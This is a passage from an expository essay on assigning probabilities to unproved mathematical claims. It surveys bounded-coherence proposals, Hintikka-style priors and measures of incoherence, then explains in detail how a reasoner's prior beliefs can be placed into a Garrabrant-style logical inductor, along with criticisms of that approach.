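If the set contains just O, ¬O and their combinations, O can have probability 0.5. If it also contains the ten claims about the digit's value and the fact that exactly one is true, each claim can have probability 1/10, and the five odd values add up to 0.5. If it contains every step of a calculation of the digit, O must have probability 0 or 1. *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* similarly suggests that, in everyday reasoning, the only sentences that must be certain may be the truth-table consequences of the basic sentences in a person's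 prior, since nobody needs to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem to calculate the odds at poker.

A boundary of this sort avoids a problem that Elga and Rayo raise for more demanding standards. It seems irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny", but a standard that requires a reasoner to respect all *obvious* implications like this one cannot excuse them from all the others. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If the probability never falls from one sentence to the next, then P(Aₙ) is at least P(A₁), even if it is far from obvious that A₁ implies Aₙ.

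The calculation of a digit is such a chain, because each sentence describes what is on the page after one more line of working and obviously implies the next. A reasoner who is certain of the first line and gives 0.5 to the last must break the rule somewhere. Allowing small violations doesn't help much, since a drop of 0.0005 at each of a thousand steps takes the probability from 1 to 0.5. In Gaifman's version, nobody has considered most of these lines, so they have no probabilities and the chain has gaps.

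*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability (2022)* limits the amount of reasoning as well. It uses a hierarchy of logics, in which the depth k is the number of suppositions a reasoner may make one inside another. At depth 0, the reasoner can use only information they already have, such as getting "C" from "A" and "A implies C". Getting "C" from "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C" takes depth 1, because the reasoner has to consider both the case where A is true and the case where it is false.

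The program treats a prior belief as a constraint on the probability of some sentence. It searches for a tree of suppositions, and weights on the ends of its branches, that satisfy all the constraints. A tree of depth k has 2ᵏ − 1 places where the reasoner makes a supposition. With 20 sentences to choose from, there are at most 20 trees at depth 1, 8,000 at depth 2 and 1.28 billion at depth 3. For any fixed depth, the work grows polynomially with the number of sentences, whereas a full truth table doubles in size with each new unit.

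This replaces the standard of being obvious with that of being quick to check by computer. A chain of ten thousand simple steps still has depth 0 and a computer can follow it quickly, though no person would call its conclusion obvious. The method therefore works better for a machine than as a description of everyday standards of rationality. It also treats quantified sentences as units, so it still allows a probability of 0.5 for O unless someone lists the steps of the calculation.

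### Making a finite system learn

In *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), Paul Christiano proposes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences with quantifiers and updating those probabilities on observations. In its announcement, MIRI called the algorithm *tractable*, meaning that it needs only a manageable amount of computation. The main difficulty is to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough that a limited reasoner can meet it, without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn correctly from evidence.

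A simple design, which is not Christiano's own algorithm, illustrates why this is difficult. Suppose the reasoner is considering fifty claims. Full propositional coherence involves 2⁵⁰ combinations of truth values, about a million billion. To save work, the reasoner could keep a small table for each pair of claims, with probabilities for "both", "only the first", "only the second" and "neither". The 1,225 pairs take only 4,900 numbers. Each table must add up to 1, a claim must have the same probability in every table where it appears, and any combination the reasoner knows to be impossible must get 0.

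Many sets of tables satisfy these constraints. The reasoner can choose among them by minimum relative entropy, starting from a rough reference table for each pair of claims and adjusting the tables as little as possible overall. Prior beliefs can enter through the reference tables, the probabilities the reasoner insists on, and the choice of which fifty claims to consider. Setting the probability of O to 0.5 fixes one number in each of the 49 tables that contain O.

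However, pairwise tables can each be coherent but jointly contradictory. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and the reasoner is certain that any two of them differ in truth value. Each pair's table is coherent, with probability 1/2 for each of the two ways the claims can differ. But there are only two truth values, so at least two of the three claims must have the same one.

The contradiction appears when the reasoner learns, for example, that A is true. The tables then give B and C probability 0, although the reasoner was certain that exactly one of B and C is true. A table for every set of three claims would catch this error, but these tables would contain 156,800 numbers and still miss some contradictions that involve four claims.

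A reasoner who keeps tables only for pairs of claims also has trouble updating. After learning A, the reasoner can find the new probability of each claim but not the new table for B and C, because that requires the old table for A, B and C. The reasoner could instead add P(A) = 1 to the constraints and solve for all the tables again. This produces a full set of tables if any set satisfies the constraints, but the new probability of B may differ from the old probability of B given A, in which case the reasoner is no longer following Bayes' rule.

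Christiano's report also considers how physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. It treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what people observe. For example, suppose a reasoner assigns O a probability of 0.5 and thinks a calculator is right 99% of the time, whatever the answer. If the calculator reports "odd", the probability of O rises to 0.99. If a second, independent calculator that is right 90% of the time then reports "even", the probability falls to about 0.92.

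A reasoner who is coherent over PA can learn only whether the machines are reliable. Weakening coherence therefore lets a reasoner use evidence that mathematicians rely on, such as computer output and the testimony of colleagues.

### Beliefs on a tree of possibilities

Treating quantified sentences as units discards their structure. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) preserves much of this structure by using the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's method for listing every kind of world that a sentence could describe. The list is finite even if the worlds contain infinitely many things, because it records which kinds of individuals exist instead of naming each one.

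Suppose a language's only relation is "less than", and its sentences have at most two nested quantifiers. An individual either is or isn't less than itself, which gives two options. A second individual can relate to the first and to itself in eight ways. Any combination of these eight may occur, which gives 2⁸ = 256 options. So there are 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of individual. A world may or may not contain each kind, which makes 2⁵¹² possible descriptions of a world, a number with 155 digits. "Every individual has a smaller one" is true under some of these descriptions and false under the rest.

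Each description splits into more detailed ones when another nested quantifier is allowed, so the descriptions form a tree. A prior spreads a total weight of 1 over the branches, and the way the weight divides at each fork represents prior beliefs. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the descriptions that make up its standard form. Huang credits Hintikka with the idea of weighting the descriptions and uses it to model how someone might learn to find proofs.

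Some descriptions contain hidden contradictions, and no program can detect them all. As a result, equivalent sentences can get different probabilities. Suppose there are only four descriptions, with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fourth has a contradiction nobody has noticed. Let φ cover the first two and ψ cover the first, second and fourth. The two sentences are equivalent because the fourth description can't be true of anything, but φ has probability 0.7 and ψ has 0.8. When someone discovers the contradiction, the reasoner removes the fourth description and rescales the other weights. Both sentences then get 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

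Huang deliberately allows equivalent sentences to have different probabilities. Making the probabilities always equal would require a way of proving which sentences are equivalent, but the probabilities are themselves supposed to help find proofs.

We can include enough axioms of arithmetic to calculate the digit of π, then consider the descriptions compatible with them at a given depth. We can give half the weight to descriptions in which O is true and half to those in which it is false, even though every description in one of the two groups must be contradictory. The probability of O stays at 0.5 until the reasoner has found those contradictions.

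Huang also requires beliefs to be *reasonable*, meaning that a possibility keeps some weight until the reasoner has falsified it. This is the non-dogmatic condition with "ruled out" read as "ruled out so far". It prohibits certainty about O before a calculation but permits any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Huang describes a game for choosing better weights, in which players take turns trying to determine whether a description is consistent. Programs could in principle improve their weights by playing against themselves, as they have in chess and Go. A prover based on reasonable beliefs would never accept a false proof, but it would be sure to find every proof only once its beliefs were logically omniscient. Huang did not build the system and calls the analysis a thought experiment, because the number of descriptions grows far too fast. Merging descriptions that differ only in unimportant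 ways would keep the tree smaller, but the prover could then no longer find some proofs.

### Measuring the shortfall

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead keep full coherence as the standard and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. On this view, assigning probability 0.5 to O is incoherent to some degree.

The measure uses the sure loss from the betting argument. Since doubling every bet doubles the loss, the loss has to be divided by the size of the bets. There are several ways to measure that size, and a simple one is to add up the tickets' stated payoffs. Suppose the digit is odd. A reasoner who gives O a probability of 0.5 sells a $1 ticket on O for 50 cents and is bound to lose 50 cents, so the degree of incoherence is 0.5. With a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.1. If the digit is even, a probability of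 0.5 still scores 0.5, but 0.9 scores 0.9. So 0.5 is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know the answer, because its worst possible score is the lowest.

The same measure gives a strange result for the ten possible values of the digit. The table compares a sensible reasoner, who gives each value 1/10, with a foolish one, who gives each value 1/2, so that the probabilities add up to 5. It scores both in three ways, and lower is better. The second row uses a bookie who knows only that exactly one value is correct. The third row adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth.

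| Measure | 1/10 for each value | 1/2 for each value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss to a bookie who knows the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sure loss to a bookie who knows only that one value is correct | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total squared error | 0.9 | 2.5 |

A bookie who knows the digit can buy the ticket on the correct value from the sensible reasoner for 10 cents and collect a dollar, making 90 cents. The bookie can make 50 cents on every ticket traded with the foolish reasoner, but no more than that on any one ticket. The foolish reasoner therefore scores better on the measure in the first row.

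The second row ranks the two correctly, but only because it leaves out what the bookie could learn by calculating the digit. Its standard is in effect Hacking's, applied to facts that the reasoner already knows. The third row is also sensible, but it measures accuracy and does not depend on betting. So keeping full coherence as the standard doesn't by itself identify reasonable beliefs about mathematics, because much also depends on how one measures the distance from coherence.

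### What makes one prior better than another?

The proposals of Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all permit a probability of 0.5 for O, but like propositional coherence they also permit foolish ones, such as 0.99 or 0.01. They don't constrain the probabilities of two related claims relative to each other until the reasoner recognises how the claims are related.

A defender can fairly reply that the probability axioms are only minimum requirements. Coherence permits someone to give 0.99 to "the next toss of this coin will land heads" for no reason, and most Bayesians don't expect the axioms to forbid it. But a prior over coin tosses that allows learning from experience will gradually correct a bad start. A rule like Hacking's applies to each moment separately, so it doesn't ensure that a reasoner who has seen many digits of π will learn anything about the next.

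Accuracy gives a reason to prefer 0.5. Suppose a reasoner assigns the same probability to "this digit is odd" for a hundred distant digits, and half of them turn out to be odd. At 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 for each digit. At 0.9, it is 0.01 for the odd digits and 0.81 for the even ones, for an average of 0.41. The reasoner can see that 0.5 is better just by knowing that about half the digits are odd, without knowing which ones. The Benford test applies the same idea to the first digits of enormous numbers. Accuracy over many cases gives less guidance for a conjecture like Fermat's Last Theorem, because there is no agreed family of similar conjectures to compare it with.

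Another response is to constrain how a reasoner's probabilities may change over time, an approach that Elga and Rayo say Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring developed in 2020. A person can then count as logically competent because they would accept each step of a proof on considering it, even if they have not yet reached the conclusion. This explains why it is a mistake to stay at 0.5 after calculating the digit correctly, but not why the person should have started at 0.5.

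Elga and Rayo prefer to give one person several coherent probability assignments, each for use in a different situation. They compare two people who are trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other has this information when asked about "dreamt" but not when looking at the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent this with a table that lists the probabilities the person uses in each situation. Rational people should act on the assignment for their current situation, and each shift of attention should make a new batch of obvious logical facts available to them.

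This avoids the problem with chains of obvious steps, because the probabilities at the start and end of a long calculation can belong to different assignments. But Elga and Rayo's assignments give probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and the digit of π is the same in every possible world, so no assignment can give 0.5 to the proposition that the digit is odd. The 0.5 has to be the probability of something that varies between worlds, such as whether a certain string of words expresses a truth.

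In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz accepted that some apparent ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about words. Someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may be unsure whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. But many cases are different, as when Schwarz explained to a ten-year-old why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. The child already knew each of these facts but had never put them together.

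Schwarz therefore sees the problem as one of access to information. A poor chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows how all the pieces move, and it would be odd to say the player believes in an impossible position where the mate doesn't work. Splitting the player's beliefs into separate fragments is closer to the truth but still too simple, because the same player may easily combine two or three facts but fail to combine seven or eight. A better model would describe how people store information and retrieve it in the form they need. Schwarz is unsure whether a simple, general model of this kind exists.

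This seems the most accurate description of someone who is wondering about O. They know enough to calculate the digit and lack only the time. But the description doesn't settle which probability they should assign, since lack of access is equally compatible with 0.5 and 0.99. A reasoner who prefers 0.5 is relying on something else, such as the frequency of odd digits among those already calculated or the absence of any reason to favour one parity. The rules for limited coherence allow but don't require these considerations to shape a prior. Logical inductors, which are coherent only in the limit, must eventually respect such frequencies.

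## Does logical induction let a reasoner's priors matter?

Hacking's rule applies to one moment at a time, but *logical induction* is a criterion for the whole sequence of probabilities that a reasoner gives over time. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction*, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. A reasoner who meets the criterion eventually learns many mathematical patterns, which might suggest that prior beliefs don't matter.

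Suppose that in 1990 our number theorist sets up a logical inductor over ZFC. The theorist assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to Fermat's Last Theorem and 0.7 to Con(ZFC), the statement that the axioms of ZFC do not lead to a contradiction. ZFC proves Fermat's Last Theorem. If, as most mathematicians assume, everything ZFC proves about the natural numbers is true, then it neither proves nor disproves Con(ZFC).

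### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. The price is the sentence's probability on that day, and anyone may buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program searches for proofs and publishes more theorems of ZFC each day.

If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, shares in Con(ZFC) would never pay. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares in every *plausible world*, which is any assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with truth tables and the theorems published so far. Suppose a share in Con(ZFC) costs $0.20 and a share in its negation costs $0.30. A trader who buys ten of each spends $5. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in each plausible world, so the shares are worth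 $10 in all of them, and the trader has gained $5 even though ZFC will never prove either sentence. Valuing shares this way repairs the betting argument for coherence, which supported only half of the addition rule when bets paid out only after a proof.

A trader is *efficient* if a program can produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. It *exploits* the prices if its losses stay below some fixed amount in every plausible world on every day, while its highest plausible gain grows without limit. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits them.

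The criterion permits the probability of 0.9 because it forbids only unlimited gains. Suppose a trader buys one share of Fermat every day. If the price stays at $0.90 for 1,000 days and then rises to $1 when a proof appears, the trader gains $100. If the price stayed at $0.90 forever, the gain would grow by ten cents a day without limit. So the reasoner has to reach 1 eventually, but the criterion sets no deadline.

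Similar traders force the prices to converge, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They also force the limits to be coherent over ZFC.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. On day n, it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient one. The list pairs each program with each polynomial time limit, and a program that misses its limit makes no trade that day.
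2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy's orders shrink whenever they could push its losses past its budget in some plausible world.
3. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by a weight of 2^(-k-b) and adds up all the results.
4. It finds prices at which this combined trade gains at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world.

The proof that this works is by contradiction. Over all the days together, the combined trade gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Its copies can lose at most $2 in total, because their budgets multiplied by their weights add up to 2. If some efficient trader exploited the prices, a copy of it with a large enough budget would too. That copy's weighted gains would grow without limit, and the other copies could offset at most $2 of them, so the combined trade would gain more than $1, which is impossible.

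In step 4, today's orders depend on today's prices, and the prices depend on the orders. To handle this circularity, the algorithm requires each trader to submit its orders as a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a sale. Prices can then be adjusted by a rule that raises each one by the number of shares the combined trade would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trade buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain anything. The program tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

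Without continuity there might be no such prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below $0.50" at any price below $0.50, sell it at any other price, and always profit. If orders must be continuous, the price settles so close to $0.50 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

### Four places to put a belief

The theorist could put a prior belief into the prices of the first days, the weights of the traders, a condition on all the probabilities, or the list of axioms. The table shows what each option can do for the two sentences.

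| Where the belief goes | Fermat's Last Theorem | Con(ZFC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of the first days | 0.9 for as long as the theorist chooses, 1 in the limit | 0.7 for as long as the theorist chooses, no control over the limit |
| Weights of the traders | Near 0.9 on most days until the proof, 1 in the limit | 0.7 in the limit |
| Conditioning on the sentence | 1 in the limit | 1 in the limit |
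| Adding the sentence as an axiom | 1 in the limit | 1 in the limit |

### The prices of the first days

The theorist can post 0.9 and 0.7 for the first thousand days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a sequence meets the criterion, because a trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on those days. In their example, someone sets every price on the 23rd day to 0.

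The same theorem shows why these prices matter little in the long run. If the theorist overwrites the early prices and leaves the later ones alone, the limits don't change. If the algorithm instead treats the new prices as its own history, later prices might differ, because traders can react to past prices and their remaining budgets depend on past gains. But the theorist would have no simple way to aim for a limit of 0.7.

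### The weights of the traders

Suppose a trader has a target of 0.7 for Con(ZFC). At price p, it buys 0.7 − p shares, or sells if that number is negative. If it is the only trader, the price must be 0.7. If there is one other trader, with a target of 0.4 and a third of the first trader's weight, their orders cancel at a price of 0.625, the weighted average of the two targets.

The algorithm's list includes far more complex traders than these, but one well-funded trader can still determine the limit. If we add the trader with target 0.7 to the combined trade at full weight, then on a day with price p, that trader gains (0.7 − p)(1 − p) if Con(ZFC) is true and loses (0.7 − p)p if it is false. The average of these results, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, is (0.7 − p)², which is never negative.

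The combined trade still gains less than $1 in total, and the other traders can still lose at most $2. So the new trader gains less than $3 whether Con(ZFC) is true or false, and its average gain is also below $3. If the daily prices are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

(0.7 − p₁)² + (0.7 − p₂)² + (0.7 − p₃)² + … ≤ 3

The price therefore differs from 0.7 by more than 0.1 on fewer than 300 days, and it converges to 0.7. Because the average gain is never negative, the new trader can lose at most $7 if Con(ZFC) is false and less if it is true, so a budget of $8 lets it trade forever. Since its losses are bounded, the earlier proof still applies and the prices still meet the criterion.

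The argument works because ZFC never decides Con(ZFC), so both truth values stay plausible forever. It extends to any finite list of sentences. The theorist assigns positive fractions that add up to 1 to the combinations of truth values that the theory does not refute, and adds a trader with a target for each combination. The limits of logical inductors are therefore *dense* among the coherent assignments, meaning that for any coherent assignment, finite list of sentences and margin of error, some logical inductor has limits within that margin on the whole list. Like minimum relative entropy, this method turns a few chosen beliefs into a coherent assignment over the whole language, but it also produces usable prices before the limit.

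Suppose the theorist instead adds a trader with a target of 0.9 for Fermat and a budget of $28. Until a proof appears, both truth values are plausible and the same calculation applies, so the price is below 0.8 on fewer than 300 days. After the proof, only worlds in which Fermat is true remain plausible, so the trader loses money whenever it sells at a price between $0.90 and $1. It loses at most a quarter of a cent a day, so it can keep selling for more than 11,000 days, but its budget is finite and the price still approaches $1.

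Of the proposals, this comes closest to what the number theorist of 1990 wanted, but it makes the belief hard to change. If someone found strong evidence for Fermat short of a proof, the same trader would push the price back towards 0.9. Giving the trader a hundredth of the weight lets others move the price more easily, and the 300 days become 30,000. So the theorist has to choose both a probability and how firmly to hold it.

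The algorithm's own list already includes traders with these targets, but they have too little money to guarantee a result. All copies of a single trader together risk at most $1, while the trader with target 0.7 might have to lose $7. Without an added trader, the order of the list affects the limit in ways that are hard to predict.

Garrabrant and colleagues do prove a lower bound that favours simple sentences. If the theory does not refute φ, the limit of its price is at least

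C · 2^(-κ(φ))

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant for the whole inductor. If the theory does not prove φ, the limit is also at most 1 minus this amount. The bound resembles the minimum probabilities of the Demski prior, but C is unknown and may be tiny. For Con(ZFC) on its own, the theorem therefore says only that the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is more informative about an infinite family of sentences that a program can print in order, because the bound for the n-th sentence then shrinks no faster than roughly 1/n².

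### Conditioning

A theorist who accepts Con(ZFC) can condition on it by dividing each day's price for "φ and Con(ZFC)" by that day's price for Con(ZFC). The resulting prices form a logical inductor over ZFC plus Con(ZFC). Early prices may be incoherent, so the definition caps the ratio at 1. Without the cap, prices of 0.12 for the conjunction and 0.01 for Con(ZFC) would give a probability of 12.

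The theorist can also condition on Fermat's Last Theorem, but this only makes its probability approach 1 sooner than it would have anyway. Before the proof appears, the theorist can condition on the theorem being false and ask what would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues think the answers are likely to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to appear, but they have no theorem showing this, because the probability of the condition goes to 0.

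Conditioning on a statement means accepting it fully, but the theorist wanted to give it a probability of 0.7. Jeffrey conditioning would do this by mixing two conditioned assignments, but a mixture of logical inductors is not guaranteed to be a logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives two inductors whose average fails the criterion. For each n, let φₙ say that the first inductor's price for φₙ on day n is below $0.50. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach $0.50, as in the earlier example. The second inductor's prices approach the correct values of 0 or 1, which they can do if it has time to calculate the first inductor's prices. The average is then close to $0.75 when φₙ is true and close to $0.25 when it is false. A trader can buy in the first case, sell in the second, and gain about 25 cents each time.

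One can also condition on more sentences each day. *Universal Inductors* starts with no axioms and treats each basic sentence as one bit of an infinite random string. Conditioning this prior on the axioms of PA gives an inductor over PA, and conditioning it on the axioms of ZFC gives one over ZFC. The post asks whether the limits of any two such inductors must dominate each other, meaning that each gives every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. If so, the choice of traders could not make the probabilities that two reasoners assign to the same strings differ by ever-larger factors in the limit.

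Even then, two reasoners might not end up agreeing. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports Tom Sterkenburg's theorem that for any two versions of Solomonoff's universal predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, even though each version dominates the other.

### The axioms

Someone who is certain of Con(ZFC) has to condition on it or add it as an axiom, because no logical inductor over ZFC gives it a price that approaches 1. The reason is easiest to see for a price that approaches 0. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price falls below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar but collects more and more shares. If the theory does not refute the sentence, a world in which all these shares are worth $1 always remains plausible, so the trader exploits the prices. If the theory does not prove the sentence,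 a trader can similarly exploit a price that approaches 1 by selling shares.

Adding a conjecture as an axiom is riskier than funding a trader to support it. Suppose ZFC refutes the conjecture. If the theorist had added it as an axiom, no plausible worlds would remain once the proof program published the contradiction. No trader could then make further gains by the official definition, so every sequence of prices would meet the criterion, including absurd ones. If the theorist had funded a trader instead, the trader would have lost its budget and the conjecture's price would have gone to 0.

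The theorist can also choose the order in which the program publishes theorems. A misleading order can distort prices for a while, but it can't make them swing between 0 and 1 forever, because prices converge under any computable order. Eisenstat's prior, which updates by Bayes' rule, offers similar protection but learns little from patterns.

### Patterns that every inductor learns

Logical inductors are uniformly coherent, so when a program quickly prints one theorem for each day, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1. If the price kept falling below $0.99, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, make at least a cent and repeat the trade. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, it was reasonable for him to believe new ones before finding proofs.

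Inductors also learn relations between claims that they can't yet decide. Suppose a program prints groups of seven sentences, and ZFC proves that exactly three sentences in each group are true. The sum of the seven prices for the n-th group on day n approaches 3 as n grows, even if working out which three are true would take far longer.

Logical induction goes beyond uniform coherence by requiring a probability near 1/10 for each possible value of a distant digit, if the digits are hard enough to predict. Take a series of digits of π at positions that grow extremely fast. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the series in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of "the n-th of these digits is a 7" on day n approaches $0.10, so an inductor has the ability that the Benford test measures.

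The result covers some cases where the observed frequency never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, where the sentences within each cluster all state that the same distant digit is even. Each new cluster outweighs all the earlier ones, so the proportion of true sentences swings up and down forever. The prices still approach $0.50 if the digits are unpredictable. After a large true cluster, the record might make 0.5 look like a poor forecast, although no efficient method could have done better.

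A logical inductor that expects the prices of a series of conjectures to rise must also eventually learn to raise them in advance. More precisely, if a series of sentences can be generated quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the price the inductor expects that sentence to have on a chosen later day. This is close to the iterated estimation that Christiano and colleagues wanted from heuristic estimators.

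A prior can delay this learning but not prevent it. Suppose the theorist expects few 7s and funds a trader that sells shares in "this digit is a 7" whenever the price is above $0.05. About one in ten of these shares turns out to be worth $1, so the trader loses money on average whenever it sells below $0.10. It eventually runs out of money, though a larger budget would last longer.

These theorems constrain the theorist's beliefs about individual conjectures less, because they don't restrict the price of a single sentence on a particular day. The price of Fermat's Last Theorem can stay near 0.9 for years while the inductor learns the frequencies of digits and the relations between other claims.

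### Criticisms and replies

The most serious complaint is that the criterion gives guarantees only in the long run. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so the prices over the first million days could be anything. No program can calculate how long to wait, either. If a program could take any theorem and margin of error and output a day after which the theorem's price stayed within that margin of $1, we could use it to decide which sentences are theorems.

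Every prior coherent over PA has the same difficulty, because none has a computable error bound. A particular algorithm can also offer more than the criterion requires. For example, the 300-day limit came from the amounts of money in the algorithm, and the criterion alone would not have provided it. If a program uses only the first thousand traders on the list, the same proof shows that none of those thousand can exploit it. But these guarantees only protect against certain betting strategies, and don't ensure that next year's price for a conjecture will be sensible.

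The criterion also rules out prices that never change. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that such prices fail even if they are the limits of a logical inductor. A trader can exploit them by spending $1 on shares of an unlikely undecidable sentence, selling the shares the next day at the same price, and spending the dollar on a less likely sentence, and so on. It never risks more than $1, but as the prices of the chosen sentences fall towards 0, the dollar buys more and more shares. Their highest plausible value therefore grows without limit, which counts as exploitation. The post also discusses a stricter definition, under which the trader's value must actually tend to infinity. This trader would not meet it, because most of its bets are worthless in any given world. The stricter definition seems closer to the original idea of a bettor who gets rich, since this trader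 never has to win anything.

Another criticism is that the algorithm is far too slow to use. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no program can carry out but which resembles practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts. They suggest using a small collection of fast traders in a limited area of mathematics and finding approximate prices by standard optimisation, but did not test this. A commenter replying to *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* predicts that efficient versions exist for large, natural classes of problems, but acknowledges that none is known yet.

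The same discussion considers the complaint that the algorithm is like a program that writes books by generating all possible strings of characters in an arbitrary order. The reply is that the order need not be arbitrary, because simple trading strategies are more likely to be useful and should come first. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't determine the weights, because which strategies count as simple depends on the programming language, just as the Demski prior depends on which ideas have their own symbols.

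Beliefs are also hard to translate into weights for the traders on the list, because a trader's weight is not the probability that the trader is right. One useful trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It improves the prices without predicting whether φ is true, and it can do so alongside many other traders. A reasoner can fund traders that have explicit targets for a few chosen claims, but the criterion does not specify how to handle the other claims.

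Even after the reasoner has chosen every weight, more than one list of prices may be acceptable. Suppose the combined trade for a sentence is to buy p − 0.5 shares at price p, so that it buys above $0.50 and sells below it. At $0.50 it makes no trade, at $1 it buys shares that cannot rise in value, and at $0 it sells shares that cannot fall in value. The trade cannot make money at any of these three prices, so the sentence's probability that day could be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which price the program tries first.
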